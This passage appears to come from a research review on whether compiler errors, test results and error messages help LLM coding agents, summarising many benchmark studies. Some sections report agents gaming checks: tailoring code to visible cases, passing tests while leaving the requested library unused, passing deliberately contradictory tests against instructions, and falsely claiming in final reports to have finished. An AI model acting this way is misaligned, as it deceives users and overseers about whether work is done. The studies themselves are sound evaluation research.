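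More programs compiled, but few more were correct. Gcc's messages don't show whether a program does what the user asked. For most models, similarity to the reference solutions hardly changed, though this is a weak measure because the same task can have many good solutions. Kjellberg and colleagues also checked by hand the programs that all 16 models wrote for three of the tasks in each setting. If we add up their verdicts, correct programs rose from 12 to 16 out of 48, partly correct ones rose from 10 to 18, and incorrect ones fell from 26 to 14. An increase of four correct programs on three tasks could easily be chance.

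### Feedback on what a program computes

Agents can also receive feedback on their programs' output, as they did in *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Datalog is a language in which the programmer writes logical rules and the computer derives every fact that follows from them. For example, two rules can define which towns a driver can reach, given a list of direct roads between towns. A town is reachable if a direct road leads there, or if a direct road leads to another town from which it is reachable. The second rule is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. Many programs also need auxiliary relations, which are intermediate concepts that the programmer has to invent. Soufflé, the version of Datalog used in the study, rejects any program that uses such a relation without declaring it.

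The benchmark has 136 tasks, each with a question in plain English and a description of the data format. In text-only use, a model had one attempt. The agents, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, had file and command-line tools and up to four turns. After each turn, the harness ran the program on a sample data set and returned either the compiler error or some of the rows where the output was wrong. The task ended early if the sample output was correct. The final score measured exact match on held-out tests that used other data.

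| Average over three runs of 136 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Claude Opus 5, text only | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 53.2% | 83.1% | 64.2% | 86.8% |
| Programs that did not compile | 35.0 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| Programs that compiled but were wrong | 28.7 | 22.7 | 29.0 | 17.0 |

These are large gains in correctness on hidden tests, and the compiler study did not show such gains. Compile failures nearly disappeared. The number of wrong programs fell by less, but the table understates how many the agents repaired, because a program that first failed to compile may later compile and be counted as wrong. Most of the remaining wrong programs were for tasks that involve recursion.

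Several differences besides feedback could have contributed, the simplest being missing declarations. Li and colleagues wrote a script that adds these declarations without changing any rule. The script alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's text-only score from 53.2% to 59.8% but made no difference to Claude Opus 5.

Information about the expected output probably mattered more. When an agent's program was wrong, the feedback could include rows from the correct result, which the text-only model never received. When Li and colleagues added one example of input and correct output to the text-only prompt, exact match rose by an average of 6.9 points across six models. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 64.2% to 75.7%, about half the gap to its score as an agent. A user who has such an example can paste it into a chat. The other 11 points or so reflect the combined effect of running the program, taking more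 turns and having command-line tools, which Li and colleagues acknowledge their design does not separate.

Retries are again a possible explanation. By the same reasoning as before, four blind attempts with a perfect filter could reach at most 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 98% for Claude Opus 5. Both figures are higher than the agents' scores. Real retries would fall below these limits because the sample data was not a perfect filter, and some programs that passed on it failed the held-out tests. A baseline with four attempts and the example in the prompt would have shown how far below.

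Li and colleagues also tested reasoning without tools by running DeepSeek V4 Flash in text-only use with its reasoning mode on and off. Exact match was almost the same, at 45.3% with reasoning and 43.4% without, and fewer programs compiled with reasoning (60.0% against 67.9%). But after the script added missing declarations, the score rose to 57.1% with reasoning and stayed at 43.4% without it. The model wrote much better rules when it reasoned, but lost most of the benefit by leaving out declarations, an error the compiler reports immediately. This test covered only one model and one unusual language, and Claude Opus 5 lost nothing to missing declarations. Still, better reasoning and compiler feedback would clearly fix different mistakes in this case.

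### Whether agents that test more succeed more

Agents with tools differ in how much they use them to test their work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 recorded runs in which 19 agents attempted the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined 14 models with eight harnesses.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, and found that successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs. Across all tasks, every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but that difference is misleading because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. Steps include reading and editing code, so the same-task comparison shows that agents that did more work on a task tended to succeed, but not that testing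 was the reason.

Agents that spent a larger share of their steps running tests and other checks solved more issues overall, with a correlation of 0.50 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Claude Opus 4.5 in one harness spent 39% of its steps on checks and solved 79% of the issues, while GPT-4 in another spent 13% and solved 23%. But Claude Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4, so it might have solved far more issues however much either of them tested. An agent built on Doubao spent 0.1% of its steps on checks and still solved 78%.

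How much an agent tests seems to depend more on its model than on its instructions. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same model in two harnesses, one with about 350 characters of instructions and the other with about 5,600, and found nearly the same number of checks per run (18.2 and 20.0). The link between testing and success may therefore mean only that better models test more. To find out whether testing helps, researchers would have to vary how much the same model tests on the same tasks.

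More feedback does not always help a model fix a bug. In one pair of runs, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 worked on the same one-line bug in the same harness, and took 37 and 36 steps respectively. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 received far more error messages but failed. It found the right file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors, and it never ran the project's tests.

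Some tasks remained unsolved despite both feedback and extra attempts. Twelve issues needed changes of ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour, yet none of the 19 agents solved any of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined runs by the best-performing agents and found that these agents located the right file every time. In ten of the twelve cases, the agents misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be, often fixing a symptom instead of its cause. Their fixes passed the tests they had written themselves, so they received no error that could have redirected them.

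### Browsing as a contrast

Web search also brings in information from outside the model, but it does not test an attempt. A search can supply a fact before the model answers, and OpenAI's results suggest that this reduces factual errors. According to Mashable's account of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged a 10.9% hallucination rate, and a lower rate with browsing on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card notes that the earlier model o3 also did better on two sets of factual questions with browsing than without.

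More recent figures from OpenAI compare error rates between models, not execution feedback with another attempt. On conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual mistakes, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors and warns against reading the rates as typical of ordinary use.

The gain from browsing supports the claim that models do better when given facts they lack. It provides little evidence about whether they learn from failure, because a model that looks up a date and answers correctly has not had to recover from a mistake.

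## Do models make use of the error messages they receive?

Feedback helps only if it changes what the model does next. The Gemini CLI agent carried on after a failed command, but one case can't show how often this happens. To measure this, researchers take a failed tool call and compare how likely the model is to generate it before and after the failure appears in its context. If the model uses the error message, the failed call should usually become less likely.

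*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) made this comparison with six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The failed call became more likely in all six.

### Why small models repeat failed calls

Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools for handling files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each test item started from a correct call, into which Gumaan put a typical mistake, such as a missing argument or a badly formatted date. The measure was the "corrective gain":

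Gain = ln P(failed call, before the attempt) − ln P(failed call, after the call and its error are in the context)

A positive gain means the model became less likely to repeat the call. Gain is a difference between natural logarithms, measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72. The average gain was −17.38 nats per call, or about −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely.

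Gumaan also reported that, among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. Under greedy decoding, where the model always generates the most probable next token, the models generated the exact failed call on 0% of items before the failure and 19% after it. The rate after the failure was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for one Qwen model, and 0% for the other two models. The 0% before the failure partly reflects the design, because Gumaan wrote the mistakes and the models might never have made them unprompted.

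The likely cause is copying. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, and the harness puts the exact text of the failed call there. To separate copying from the effect of the message, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. In the largest model, including the failed call with a neutral reply made a repeat of that call 11.67 nats more likely, and changing the reply to an error added another 2.24. Copying accounted for 83% of the total effect across the study. Because the failed and correct calls share most of their text, copying also made the correct call more likely, but by much less.

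Shortening the error message did not clearly change the probability that the model would repeat the failed call. Neither did lengthening the message with a corrective hint or instructing the model not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Python tracebacks, the reports that Python prints when a program crashes, were a partial exception. Gumaan tested three of the models on repairing faulty programs, using real output from the interpreter. The error message itself made the models slightly less likely to write the same faulty program again, but the copying effect was typically about 61 times as large, so overall they became more likely to repeat it.

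A further test was less discouraging, because keeping a record of the model's own failures worked better than deleting it. Gumaan let one model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks and make its own mistakes. With the usual record of failures, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones. When the harness deleted each failure from the context, the share rose to 80%, because greedy decoding produces the same call from the same context. Blocking exact repeats cut the share to 8%, but the model still solved only 42% of the tasks. On one task, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it.

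### Acting on exact feedback

A model may avoid repeating itself and still be unable to make the right correction. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with feedback that was always correct and complete. In one of its three kinds of task, a model had to include required words or phrases in a text with an exact word count. A program checked each draft and reported the current count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any required words or phrases that were missing. The model could revise its text up to eight times.

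The table shows the share of 480 length tasks that each of some of the 19 models completed. The last column gives the result of the earlier formula for blind retries with nine independent drafts, the same number as in a full run.

| Model | First draft | After one revision | After up to eight revisions | Ceiling for nine blind drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 99.6% | 38% |
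| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 2.3% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.5% | 12.5% | 79.4% | 27% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 43.0% | 23% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.8% | 3.1% | 30.0% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 2.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 19% |

Fourteen of the 19 models finished above their ceilings, so extra attempts alone cannot explain most of these results. The other five were all versions of Qwen3. Having a draft to edit may also have helped, but the strongest models almost certainly used the reported counts. In the compiler study, by contrast, nearly all the models finished below their ceilings.

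The weaker models often added or removed the wrong number of words. In a separate test, ten models received the same drafts with requests to add or remove between 1 and 50 words. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, typically came close to the requested change. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tended to remove too many words and add too few. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when asked to remove up to ten words or add up to twenty. But one good correction did not guarantee success over a whole run. Gemma 2 completed only 29.6% of the length tasks, where it also had to keep the required words.

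Model size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did far better than Qwen3 with 32 billion. It also finished 42 to 77 percentage points ahead of three other models when they revised the same first drafts, so its lead did not come from writing better drafts. Average success across all three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

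Models often repeated themselves on the length tasks too. About 85% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft, and 55% ended with three identical drafts in a row. Jiang and colleagues took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had started to repeat itself and removed all but the current draft and feedback. The next draft was then new more often, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM-4. Final success rose from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM-4. The old text contributed to the failures, but most runs still failed without it.

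### A diagnosis compared with a bare score

Feedback can also be accurate but leave out what matters. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on simulated optical experiments. In one, the agent measured the shape of an object by projecting patterns of light onto it. After each step, the agent received either a performance score alone or the score with a set of diagnostic measurements, each showing how far the experiment departed from a particular physical condition. The agents had the same tools and budget in both cases, and the researchers judged real progress against a reference that the agents never saw.

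When the agent received only the score, 23.6% of its decisions raised the score without improving the experiment, compared with 0.9% when it received the diagnosis. These figures rose to 39.0% and 1.9% when the instructions told the agent to put the score first. In the shape-measuring task, for example, the score could rise because the measurements appeared to cover more of the object, even if none of the new depth readings were valid.

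Xu, Zheng and colleagues also tested combining all the departures into one number and giving it to the agent alongside the score. The rate of false progress was 11.6%, compared with 39.5% for the score alone and 2.3% for the separate measurements. Agents used less of their budget when the measurements had names, units and thresholds, and even less when each came with a description of its physical meaning.

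On 270 further problems, agents with the full diagnosis reached the target and stayed there 75.8% of the time. With four alternative strategies, agents did so between 33.9% and 60.1% of the time. One of these strategies gave the agent irrelevant numbers in the same format as the diagnosis, so the extra text alone does not explain the benefit.

Much of the value came from the measurements, which experts had designed to cover what the score left out. A fixed rule that used the same measurements without a language model needed almost the same budget as the agents. It did slightly better than they did in familiar conditions and slightly worse in unfamiliar ones. Few compilers or test suites provide such a complete diagnosis.

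Models do not always correct their mistakes, even when given near-ideal explanations. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer to each question, and a worked solution where one existed, then explained the mistakes of the model being tested without revealing the answer. This tests how well models use good advice, though the feedback is not tool-grounded. With these explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" But even with up to ten rounds, every model tested, including Claude 3.7, fell short of the accuracy it could have reached by following all the sound advice. On multiple-choice questions, models often chose the same one or two options again after learning that those options were wrong. The study found no link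 between models' failure to correct their answers and their initial confidence.

### Messages that imply an action

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the wording of error messages affects current models. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Xu and Wu replayed tasks up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same point with different error messages. The table shows how often the models recovered, averaged across all five.

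| What went wrong | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a step the agent could take | Cause and a step it could not take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% | 8% |

The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the fault was in the call itself. These models could find the mistake even if the message was only "Operation failed," because the call was in the context. They depended on the message for other faults, such as an expired login. The agents recovered from 88% of rate limits when the message specified a wait of a few seconds and the call to repeat, but from only 6% when it was "Wait before retrying." These agents had no clock and could only call tools, and most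 of them stopped.

A low recovery rate is not always a sign of poor judgement. Stopping at a rate limit or a missing permission can be the right response, and in this test the repeated call succeeded without any wait. The results for expired logins are harder to excuse. GPT-6 Astra recovered 75% of the time when the message gave only the cause, but 6% when the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which it could not do, even though it had a login tool that would have solved the problem. The same addition lowered GPT-5.5's recovery by only 18 percentage points.

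Repeating a call can also be correct, for instance after a dropped connection. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that after such temporary errors, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. They had the software that runs the model restate the error in a new user message and add a sentence on what to do next, while keeping the failed call in the context. On tasks with explicit errors, success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Success did not measurably improve on a smaller set of tasks that included silently corrupted data.

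The evidence is strongest for including an action the agent can take in the error message, at least when the fault lies outside the call. Specific detail helps when it reveals a problem the model could not otherwise see, as in the optical experiments, but adds little when a capable model can already see the mistake. None of these experiments isolated the effect of giving a fault's location, though the compiler errors that fell most were those whose messages named the faulty line or missing function. Xu and Wu also cite earlier work in which coding agents repaired fewer type errors when the messages had less detail.

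The results on small models apply only partly to larger ones. Within each model family that Gumaan tested, the larger model was less prone to repetition because it copied less, not because it made better use of the message. A line fitted to the six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on the model, and Gumaan does not treat it as a forecast. Old drafts still held back models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in the word-count tasks. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed nearly all of those tasks, and changing one sentence of an error message greatly altered what GPT-6 Astra did, so it would be wrong to infer from the small models that frontier models ignore their errors. GPT-6 Astra's problem was that it gave up when a message suggested a step it could not take.

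## Does passing the tests mean the task is done?

An agent that acts on every error message will eventually see no more errors, and most agents stop then. But a clean run means only that the work passed the checks the agent ran. In the compiler study, many more programs compiled when the models had access to gcc, but few more were correct. Tests catch more errors than a compiler does, but incorrect programs sometimes pass them too.

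### Retrying until the check passes

Suppose that 20% of an agent's attempts at a task are right. Every right answer passes the agent's check, but so do 30% of wrong answers. Of 100 attempts, 20 are right and pass, 24 are wrong and pass, and 56 are wrong and fail. If the agent retries until an attempt passes, about 45% of its final results (20 of every 44) are right, up from 20% without the check, and the other 55% are wrong even though they passed.

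Retrying also hides failures. With one attempt per task, the check catches 56 of the 80 failures. With retries, all 56 of those tasks eventually pass the check, but only about 25 of the results are right and the other 31 are wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the share of right answers that pass the check, and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass. An attempt is both right and passing with probability *a* = τ*p*, and it passes at all with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the agent makes up to *N* attempts and hands in one that passed, then

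P(right result) = (*a* / *s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The ratio *a*/*s* is the share of passing results that are right, and it stays the same however often the agent tries. In the table, *p* is fixed at 20% and τ at 100%, and only the strength of the check varies.

| Wrong answers that pass | Right results, unlimited retries | Right within five attempts | Wrong but passing within five | Nothing passes within five |
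|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 5% | 83% | 62% | 12% | 25% |
| 10% | 71% | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 30% | 45% | 43% | 52% | 6% |
| 60% | 29% | 29% | 70% | under 1% |

A strict check leaves more tasks unfinished, but the user can see which ones. With a weak check, the agent finishes nearly every task, but most of the results are wrong. Whether those results are worth having depends on how much harm the wrong ones do. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models, the best number could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a right one.

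The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent, each with the same chance of being right. The table also assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but they aren't. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 40% chance of being right on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, so the average is still 20%. Of the results that pass on the first attempt, 45% are right, as before. But most tasks that still need a fifth attempt are ones the agent can't solve, so only 14% of the results that first pass on that attempt are right. With unlimited retries, 34% of results are right instead of 45%.

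Attempts are not independent, either, when an agent reads why the last one failed. It may then repair the real fault, or it may change the program just enough to pass. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied 449 software issues, each with a test that a model had written from the issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first patch passed this test for 229 issues, but 21.8% of those patches failed the project's own hidden tests. For the other 220 issues, the model had up to 15 rounds to revise the code or the test. Another 22 patches then passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Of the eight that were correct, one had already been correct before revision, and revision broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five issues. The numbers are small and the model is old, but late passes were much less trustworthy than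 early ones, as the calculation predicts.

A false-pass rate of 30% is high but plausible. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with a much larger set of tests for the same problems. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models evidently make mistakes that are harder to catch. But they also make fewer mistakes, and Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing program from a stronger model was still more likely to be correct.

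### Wrong patches that look finished

Outside benchmarks, users often have no test for the specific fix they want, and know only that the agent has submitted a change. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, found that a submission is weak evidence that the issue is resolved. Four models each attempted 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified five times, using a simple harness that offers only a command line. The agents could run code, but could not see the tests that decided whether they had resolved an issue.

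| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that resolved the issue | Submitted patches that failed | Issues with five patches, all failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 33% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% | 33 |

The last column shows what Mehta calls silent semantic failures, which are runs that finished without crashing and submitted a plausible patch that didn't work. They made up 80% of Llama 4's failed runs and 68% of GPT-5's, but only 16% of Gemini's, because Gemini more often submitted nothing. A failed run counts as a silent semantic failure if the agent submitted a patch, regardless of what it wrote about the patch.

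Running the agent again would not have exposed these failures, because the five patches for an issue tended to be similar. One issue called for removing an unwanted data conversion, but Claude and GPT-5 kept it and added a warning, and none of their ten patches passed.

Mehta tried two extra instructions as remedies. The first told the agent to explain the bug and its plan before editing. Claude's success rate barely changed, from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second told GPT-5 to write a failing test first and run it. This gave the agent more tool-grounded feedback, yet its success rate was 44.0%. The number of issues with five failing patches fell from 19 to 16. GPT-5 did somewhat better on three of the five projects and clearly worse on the other two, where writing tests used up effort on hard issues.

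A further experiment gave the agent an old bug report and code in which the bug was already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the correct code in most runs. GPT-5 left it alone in 40% of its runs, and the other three did not do so often.

Some of the failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed, about a quarter of the set, and at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal (2026) used two language models to look for tests that require details missing from the task description, and they flagged 23% of all tasks in the set. When Aggarwal relaxed the tests on the flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. An unfair test would fail the same sensible patch five times out of five,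 and Mehta counts that pattern as silent failure. Mehta's totals are therefore probably too high, especially for the eight issues that no model resolved.

All 50 issues were in Python, and Mehta leaves open whether the results would differ for compiled languages, since a compiler might catch some overconfident edits. A compiler would still miss a well-formed patch that solves the wrong problem.

### Good scores on visible cases

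Agents can also do well on the examples they see and badly on cases they don't. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five models in the Codex harness to build or improve AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. In each of ten tasks that required building a new agent, the model could try its agent on two example cases while it worked. The finished agent was then tested on six held-out cases, partly on requirements that were in the written request but not in the examples.

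In 11 of the 50 creation runs, the builder's agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

Not all of this gap comes from fitting the examples. In 58% of the held-out trials that Wang and colleagues traced, the delivered agent produced no valid result, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time. A language model that reviewed the source code did not predict these failures. With the weakest builder excluded, its code-quality ratings averaged 44.2 for agents that scored zero and 45.8 for the others. Running the agents exposed failures that the code review missed, as Willison would expect, but only when the runs included cases the builder had not seen.

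Five other tasks provide a cleaner comparison, because the builder started with an agent that already worked and the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on held-out ones. Some of the visible gain is luck, because the procedure kept the version with the highest visible score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. But Wang and colleagues found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of these 25 runs. One builder wrote fixed procedures for the kinds of task it had seen and selected them by keyword. Its agent gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on held-out ones. Some builders also claimed in their final reports that they had finished, when their own records contradicted this.

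Visible cases still helped a great deal. With none, agents for translating PDFs scored 0 on held-out cases and agents for making presentations scored 4.2. With two, the averages rose to 34.3 and 33.5. With four, they were 33.2 and 15.2, so doubling the number brought no further benefit, although each average covers only three runs. When the builder was told to write more cases and run its agent from start to finish, the PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the usual variation between runs, and the presentation score barely changed.

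### Satisfying a check without doing the task

A check may also measure something other than what the user requested, so an agent can pass it without completing the task. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers can put into their own software. The 222 tests checked a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

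In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and wrote real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the tests were available. One agent never ran them and scored 161, while the other eleven runs ended at 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, however, the demonstration page did some of the library's work itself, and the corresponding parts of the library were unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused parts, the scores did not change. The test results were accurate, since the page did behave correctly, but the user had asked for a library.

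The tests also helped. In four of its six runs with the tests available, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 scored 222 with a library that did the work, compared with 165 to 189 without the tests. But the agent based on GPT-5.5 neglected the library in all five runs where it used the tests, even when its instructions described the tests as an aid and not the goal.

The conflict is sharper when a test contradicts the request. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that no program could both follow the written specification and pass. They told the agents to prioritize the specification over the tests, so any pass violated their instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software issues when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming puzzles with one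 wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that newer models also vary on such puzzles, with rates of 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 5.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Feedback made both good and bad results more common. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and see which tests failed, the average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on the unaltered software issues and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones, where passing was the bad result. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. So part of the problem was that agents could finish only by passing the tests.

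### Whether broader checks close the gap

Those who favour execution can reply that all this is a reason to improve the checks. Adding checks does help, but only if they catch mistakes that the first one misses. In the first example, where 30% of wrong answers passed, a second independent check of the same quality would let only 9% through. The share of passing results that are right would rise from 45% to 74%, and a third such check would raise it to 90%.

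Broader tests catch faulty patches that ordinary tests miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied strengthened tests to 11,041 patches from leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds a second test suite for constraints raised in code review, which were included in the agents' instructions. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 failed the second suite.

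Tests may also help an agent avoid mistakes, not just catch them after it has stopped. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) has agents handle a series of requests for the same software. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on later requests 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the human-written tests for earlier ones. Some of that gain came from information rather than checking, because the tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on.

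More rounds of feedback from the same tests are no substitute for different tests. In one part of *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 of a model's programs passed every visible test on the first attempt, so the model revised none of them, but five then failed hidden tests.

Tests that the agent writes itself are the easiest way to broaden a check, but also the least independent. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten current agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features to build in stages. Hidden tests judged each stage, but the agents did not see the results. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 74% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. The agents' tests passed for about 77% of the stages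 that the hidden tests judged right and 70% of those they judged wrong. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of stages with passing self-tests were right.

Testing may still have helped the agents, because an agent repairs what its tests catch before it stops, leaving only the mistakes they missed. Broader testing also seemed to help, since 54.9% of stages were right when the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. But 45% of the most thoroughly checked stages still failed. In 46 of 60 failures that the researchers examined, all from stages where the agent had apparently tested everything, the first expectation the code missed was in the specifications or followed from them. The agents had therefore usually misjudged requirements they could read. The features were in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, which suggests that compilers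 do not remove the problem.

A check by a different model may be no more independent than a second test by the same model. Iyengar examined eight language models as judges of answers to maths problems, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one made almost no difference on these problems. On hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it improved results by as much as 4.8 points. These judges only read the answers, but two tests that run the same program can also miss the same mistake if both rely on one interpretation of the request.

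Stricter checks also cause more of the unfair rejections that Aggarwal found, and an agent may break a correct program while trying to pass an unfair test. One precaution is to compare the tests with the specification before the agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this partly with formal proofs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed 8.1% of conflicts, while a language model acting as judge missed 39.8%. This method can find tests that contradict the specification, but it can't find requirements that no test covers.

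## Does seeing failures make confidence more accurate?

Users could cope with agents that stop while their work is still wrong if the agents stated low confidence in wrong results and high confidence in right ones. An agent can base its confidence on the errors and test results from its own run, but there is little experimental evidence so far that models do this well.

### How far a test result should move confidence

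A text-only model has no test results, but its confidence can be estimated from the probability it assigns to each token. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) averaged these probabilities over whole programs. On two sets of short Python problems, the average was typically above 0.90 whether or not a program passed its tests. On one of the sets, the averages for passing and failing programs differed by only 0.007 to 0.012. On BigCodeBench, another set of Python tasks, two models were more confident in their failing programs than in their correct ones.

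Test results ought to be a better guide. In the previous section's example where the agent had no chance on half of the tasks, an ideally calibrated agent would state 45% confidence after passing on its first attempt. Its confidence would be 37% if it first passed on the second attempt, 28% on the third, 20% on the fourth and 14% on the fifth. An agent that ignored its failures could still be perfectly calibrated by always stating 34%, the overall share of passing results that are right, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

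The kind of test matters too. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 attempts by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to resolve software issues, focusing on the first test run by the agent that passed. When that run included the file or module containing the hidden tests, the agent's patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time. When the agent had run other project tests or only its own script, the figure was 60%. An agent stating 95% confidence after a first pass would therefore have been overconfident by 23 to 35 percentage points.

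### Search engines and code interpreters

The most direct evidence that running code tempers a model's confidence comes from Xuan and colleagues, who compared a search engine with a code interpreter. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings: without tools, with a tool but no extra training, and with a tool after reinforcement learning to use it. The search tasks were factual questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and the code tasks were mathematics problems from the AIME competition and MATH-500.

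The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong, with its accuracy on all questions in brackets. Each row's average confidence covers only questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so a tool could not change it just by fixing the easier mistakes.

| Tool and task | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, NQ | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
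| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
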